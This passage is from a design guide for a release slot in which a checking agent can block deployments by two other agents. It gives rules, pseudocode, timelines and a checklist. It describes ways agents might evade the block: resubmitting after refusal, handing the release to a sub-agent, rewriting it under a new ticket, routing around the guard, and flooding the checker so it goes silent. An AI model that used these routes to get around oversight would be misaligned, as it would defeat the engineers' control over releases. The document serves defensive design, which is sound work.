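| Attempts after refusal | Share of refusals after which the agent, or one it delegated to, resubmits the same change without new evidence | A search for a way around the block, or an unclear refusal message |
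| Repeated blocks | Blocks per 100 completed checks, by agent and by reason | An agent that repeats a mistake, or a faulty check by S |
| Unanswered objections | Share of objections and appeals with no reply by the deadline | No agent or person responsible for replying |
| Releases without clearance | Changes on the service that match no clearance in the log | A route around the guard |
| Blocks lifted by the wrong person | Share of lifted blocks that the named person did not lift | A gap between written and actual authority |
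| Unconfirmed releases | Share of releases that nobody checked, compared with the original share | A confirmation requirement that has worn away |

None of these numbers identifies a cause on its own. If blocks fall from ten a week to two, R may have improved or S may have stopped checking, so the operator should also count S's completed checks. An agent that resubmits a release after a network error is not defying a block. Someone should read a sample of the cases behind each number before penalising an agent.

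A short record without violations is weak evidence that an agent respects blocks. An agent that disregards one block in ten has about a 4% chance of respecting 30 in a row, but one that disregards one in a hundred has a 74% chance. To rule out the lower rate with similar confidence, the operator needs about 300 blocks, all respected, which may take years to accumulate at a single release slot.

The company can collect them sooner by placing test blocks in a copy of the system. Okamoto and colleagues set their tests in an ordinary workplace chat to make the models less likely to recognise them as tests, and the company should do the same. It should also test R with its usual teammates and their shared record, because agents that behave well alone may not in a team.

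## A complete specification for three agents and one release slot

The following invented specification covers R, F and S on a day when the release slot is open from 16:00 to 17:00, R has a fix ready and F has a new function. The schedule is so tight that changing one sentence of the specification can make an agent miss the slot.

### The rules in plain sentences

1. The slot is open from 16:00 to 17:00. A release takes 20 minutes, including the time to undo it if it fails, so no release starts after 16:40.
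2. Only one release runs at a time.
3. R's release goes before F's.
4. The deployment software gives S a 10-minute notice of each release. Only one notice can be open at a time, and only while no release is running.
5. While a notice is open, S may block that release without giving a reason.
6. When the notice closes, the release starts if S has reported a finished check and has not blocked it. If S has not answered, the software opens a new notice for the same release.
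7. When S blocks a release, the next agent's notice opens at once.
8. A block lapses after 30 minutes. The release may then start as soon as the slot is free, without a new notice.
9. If S reports a reproducible flaw before the block lapses, the block lasts until the release passes a test for that flaw.
10. A block attaches to the release, whichever agent submits it, and covers later versions. A clearance covers only the version in the notice.
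11. An objection that arrives after a release has started does not stop it. The software passes it to the on-call engineer, who can order the agent to undo the release.
12. The on-call engineer may lift one named block, or do S's check when S does not answer.
13. Just before a release starts, the software checks that the agent submitting it still has authority and that no freeze applies.
14. At 17:00 all notices and clearances end. Only blocks with a flaw report carry over to the next slot.

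The reasons for these choices are in "State what kind of block each party holds", "Choose which eligible agent goes first" and "Set how a block is raised, ended and overridden".

The deployment software keeps the time because agents can be bad at it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for set periods. GPT-6 Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.2 and Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. An error of 2.9 times would turn 20 minutes into about 7 minutes or 58.

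Each notice should also state when it closes. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiating under deadlines of four to six minutes. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when every turn included the time remaining.

### The same rules in pseudocode

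```
every minute from 16:00 to 17:00:

  if the running release is over:
    remove it from the list; running = none

  for each message about release x:
    S blocks x during its notice    -> close the notice

block x for 30 min
    S blocks x while x is running   -> tell the engineer
    S reports a flaw in blocked x   -> block x until it passes the test
    S or engineer finishes check    -> x.checked = true
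    engineer lifts the block on x   -> end the block

  for each release x:
    someone has edited x            -> x.checked = x.ready = false
    x's block has just ended and
      x is unchanged since notice   -> x.ready = true
    x's notice has lasted 10 min    -> close it; x.ready = x.checked

  if running = none and now <= 16:40:
    x = first ready release (R before F) whose agent has
        authority and to which no freeze applies
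    if x exists: close any open notice; running = x; start x

  if running = none and no notice is open and now <= 16:30:
    x = first release (R before F) neither blocked nor ready
    if x exists: open a notice for x

at 17:00:
  close all notices; set checked and ready to false
  end every block that has no flaw report
```

Turning sentences into code can introduce errors. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) had language models translate descriptions of seven systems into executable rules. For each of the six systems with test data, at least one model's rules gave the same or nearly the same results as hand-written ones. But one description said that an action took effect if it was not objectionable or if nobody objected, and Claude sometimes changed the "or" to "and". In a voting system, Gemini left out the rule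 that erased old votes, so those votes could count in the next round.

The reset in the last three lines of the pseudocode prevents a similar fault. If F's block lapses at 16:42, F is ready but too late to start. Without the reset, F would start at 16:00 the next day, ahead of R and without a notice. Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks* describes a comparable reset in Azure Pipelines, a release system. Azure Pipelines withdraws a release's clearance for a time window if the release has not started when the window closes, and checks again the next day.

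*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes a similar system, in which a chair assigns one shared resource. Artikis proved that the chair always has the power to assign a free resource to the best candidate. But the chair is permitted to do so only if that candidate has not had the last three turns. If only one agent keeps asking, the chair is forbidden to give it a fourth turn in a row, so the resource may stay free. The release rules avoid this problem because "R before F" only orders the agents and never forbids a lone agent to go.

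### No block, one block and two blocks

| Time | No block | S blocks R | S blocks R and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | R's notice opens | R's notice opens | R's notice opens |
| 16:06 | | S blocks R; F's notice opens | S blocks R; F's notice opens |
| 16:10 | R starts | | |
| 16:12 | | | S blocks F |
| 16:16 | | F starts | |
| 16:30 | R finishes; F's notice opens | | |
| 16:36 | | F finishes; R's block lapses and R starts | R's block lapses and R starts |
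| 16:40 | F starts | | |
| 16:42 | | | F's block lapses, too late to start |
| 16:56 | | R finishes | R finishes |
| 17:00 | F finishes | Slot closes | Slot closes |

**No block.** Rule 4 determines when F starts, because it prevents F's notice from opening while R's release is running. Without it, the notice could run during R's release and F could start at 16:30. Azure Pipelines allows this because it takes the lock only after collecting approvals. That order saves ten minutes, but S would be checking F's function against a service that did not yet have R's fix. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a safeguard that cancels an approval if the code underneath a change is updated after the review.

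**S blocks R at 16:06.** Rule 8 lets R start at 16:36. If R needed a fresh notice, it could not start until 16:46 and would miss the slot. Rule 7 gives F its turn. Without it, F would have to wait for the block on R to lapse and for R to finish, and would miss the slot.

R can finish no matter when S blocks it. F's notice and release take 30 minutes, so if S blocks R at time t, F finishes at t + 30, just as the block on R lapses. R's first notice closes at 16:10, so R can always start by 16:40. If R had to give fresh notice, it could not start until t + 40, which is early enough only if S blocks at exactly 16:00.

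This convenience makes rule 8 the weakest of the fourteen. If S doesn't report a flaw by 16:36, R's release goes live even though S never withdrew its objection and F's function has changed the service since S checked it. If S blocks R and then crashes at 16:20, before it can report the flaw, the release goes ahead as if S had cleared it. Keeping the slot open until 17:10 would leave time for a fresh notice after any block on R. A company that can spare the ten minutes should extend the slot and require that notice.

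**S also blocks F at 16:12.** The slot is idle for 24 minutes, and then R runs. Rule 1 excludes F because the block on it lapses two minutes after the last permitted start. Without that limit, F would start at 16:56 and run until 17:16. If a lapsed block required a fresh notice, R would miss the slot too and no agent would release anything.

### S does not answer

Suppose S is unreachable in 2 of every 100 slots, and R and F each have a release ready in both of those slots. Under Rule 6, a release can't start until S reports a finished check, so silence counts as refusal. The software keeps reopening R's notice. If S comes back at 16:25 and finishes its check by 16:30, R runs from 16:30 to 16:50 and F misses the slot. If S remains unreachable, both releases wait a day unless the engineer checks them. If no report were required, R would run at 16:10 and F at 16:40, with no check on either.

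The expected loss from each option follows from the earlier figures: an unchecked release has a 6% chance of being harmful, the harm would be 100, and acting now is worth 5.

| Meaning of silence | What happens to the four releases | Expected cost per 100 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | All go out unchecked | 4 × 0.06 × 100 = 24 |
| Refusal | All wait | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Which option is better depends on the value of acting now, not on the outage rate, because more frequent outages would raise both losses in proportion. If R's fix were worth 20 because the service was down, R should go ahead unchecked, but F should still wait. Rule 12 handles that emergency better than a general rule of consent, because the engineer can look at the fix first. A rule of consent is also riskier than the table suggests if an agent can cut S off, for instance by flooding it with messages, since outages might then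 coincide with bad releases.

Operators of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, have the same choice. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that they can allow or reject a request when an outside checker fails to answer, and that rejection is the default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead bases the choice on risk, and suggests a cancellation window of perhaps 30 seconds for medium-risk actions and explicit approval for irreversible ones.

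Silence counts as refusal, but the software should record it as "no answer" rather than as a block, and tell R so. A block recorded when the notice closes at 16:10 would lapse at 16:40, and rule 8 would then let R release without any check. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a language model, recommends that every refusal state who refused or that nobody was there. When a refusal leaves this out, models tend to look for a way around it.

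### R hands its release to a sub-agent

Suppose F has nothing ready, S blocks R at 16:06, and a minute later R passes the release to the deployment agent, D. Under rule 10 the block still applies, so D has to wait until 16:36 just as R would.

If the block attached to R instead, D would get its own notice at 16:07 and could start at 16:17. S could block D as well, but it would have to catch the same flaw again. If S catches 60% of harmful releases and each check is independent, a harmful release that S has already blocked has a 40% chance of getting through when D attempts it. With a second sub-agent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

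Suspending R's authority would be a poor substitute. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a design in which an agent with an inactive grant cannot delegate, so suspending R would stop this hand-off unless D also had an independent grant. It would also stop R from releasing an unrelated fix that nobody objects to.

The software still has to recognise the release when D submits it. A ticket number for the fault, together with a fingerprint of the files, would catch a plain copy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends tying a decision to the exact action and checking again if the details change after review. That is right for a clearance but too narrow for a block, so Rule 10 makes blocks broad and clearances narrow.

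D could still rewrite the fix and submit it under a new ticket. The new release would get its own notice, so S would have a chance to block it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) distinguishes refusing one action from ruling out a whole way of reaching a goal. S's block only refuses one action. To stop every change to the login code, the company needs a prohibition like the freeze.

D still needs valid authority of its own after the block lapses. Rule 13 checks this when the release starts, in line with the advice in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) to authorise each privileged action afresh, especially after handoffs and delays.

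### S objects after R has begun

With no earlier block, R starts the release at 16:10. S objects at 16:15, but under rule 11 the release continues, and the engineer decides whether R should undo it. Either way, the slot is free by 16:30, when F's notice opens.

Without rule 11, the software might treat the objection as an ordinary block and stop R five minutes into its release, with only part of the service updated.

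David and Larsen, computer scientists at Aalborg University, describe a standard modelling problem with the same structure. Several trains share one bridge, and a controller can stop a train only during its first 10 time units. After that, the train must go on to the bridge. Similarly, an agent can block a release only until the release starts.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives three ways to treat work that the system admitted before a revocation: let it drain, fence it off, or rebind it to an authority that is still valid. Rule 11 lets it drain, which is suitable only if the agent can undo the release. For any other release, the company should require both the engineer's approval and S's check before the release starts.

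The software should tell S that its objection came too late. Otherwise S may assume that it has stopped the release, and may not look at the service again.

### A checklist for any such specification

Joshi's catalogue ends with a 30-item checklist. When Joshi applied it to a program of Joshi's own, 11 items held, 14 did not and five went untested. Drafters can evidently miss a lot in their own work, so someone else should go through the list below and mark each answer as tested, believed or open, labels Joshi uses for individual rules.

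| Question | The specification fails if |
|---|---|
| Who wrote each rule? | Nobody can trace the author's authority over the matter |
| What does a block do? | Two engineers could disagree about whether an action despite the block takes effect |
| Can all the entitlements hold at once? | Some set of them has no outcome in common |
| What happens when a permission meets a prohibition? | The answer is missing, or depends on an accident of rule order |
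| Who goes first among the free agents? | Two can go at once, or one can wait forever without anyone noticing |
| What does silence mean? | The software cannot distinguish a finished check from a crash |
| How does a block end? | It is unclear whether the action may then start or needs a new check |
| What does a block attach to? | A sub-agent, a new name or a small edit gets around it |
| When is it too late to block? | An action can stop halfway with nobody able to undo it |
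| Who can overrule a block? | A party to the dispute can, or one override cancels every block |
| What carries over to the next round? | An old clearance, vote or notice still counts |
| Does every action pass through the guard? | An agent has a key or a route that avoids it |
| Has anyone tested all the rules together? | Some state passes every rule but clears no agent when one is free |
| How will the company notice a breach? | The log has no record of refusals, retries and uncleared actions |
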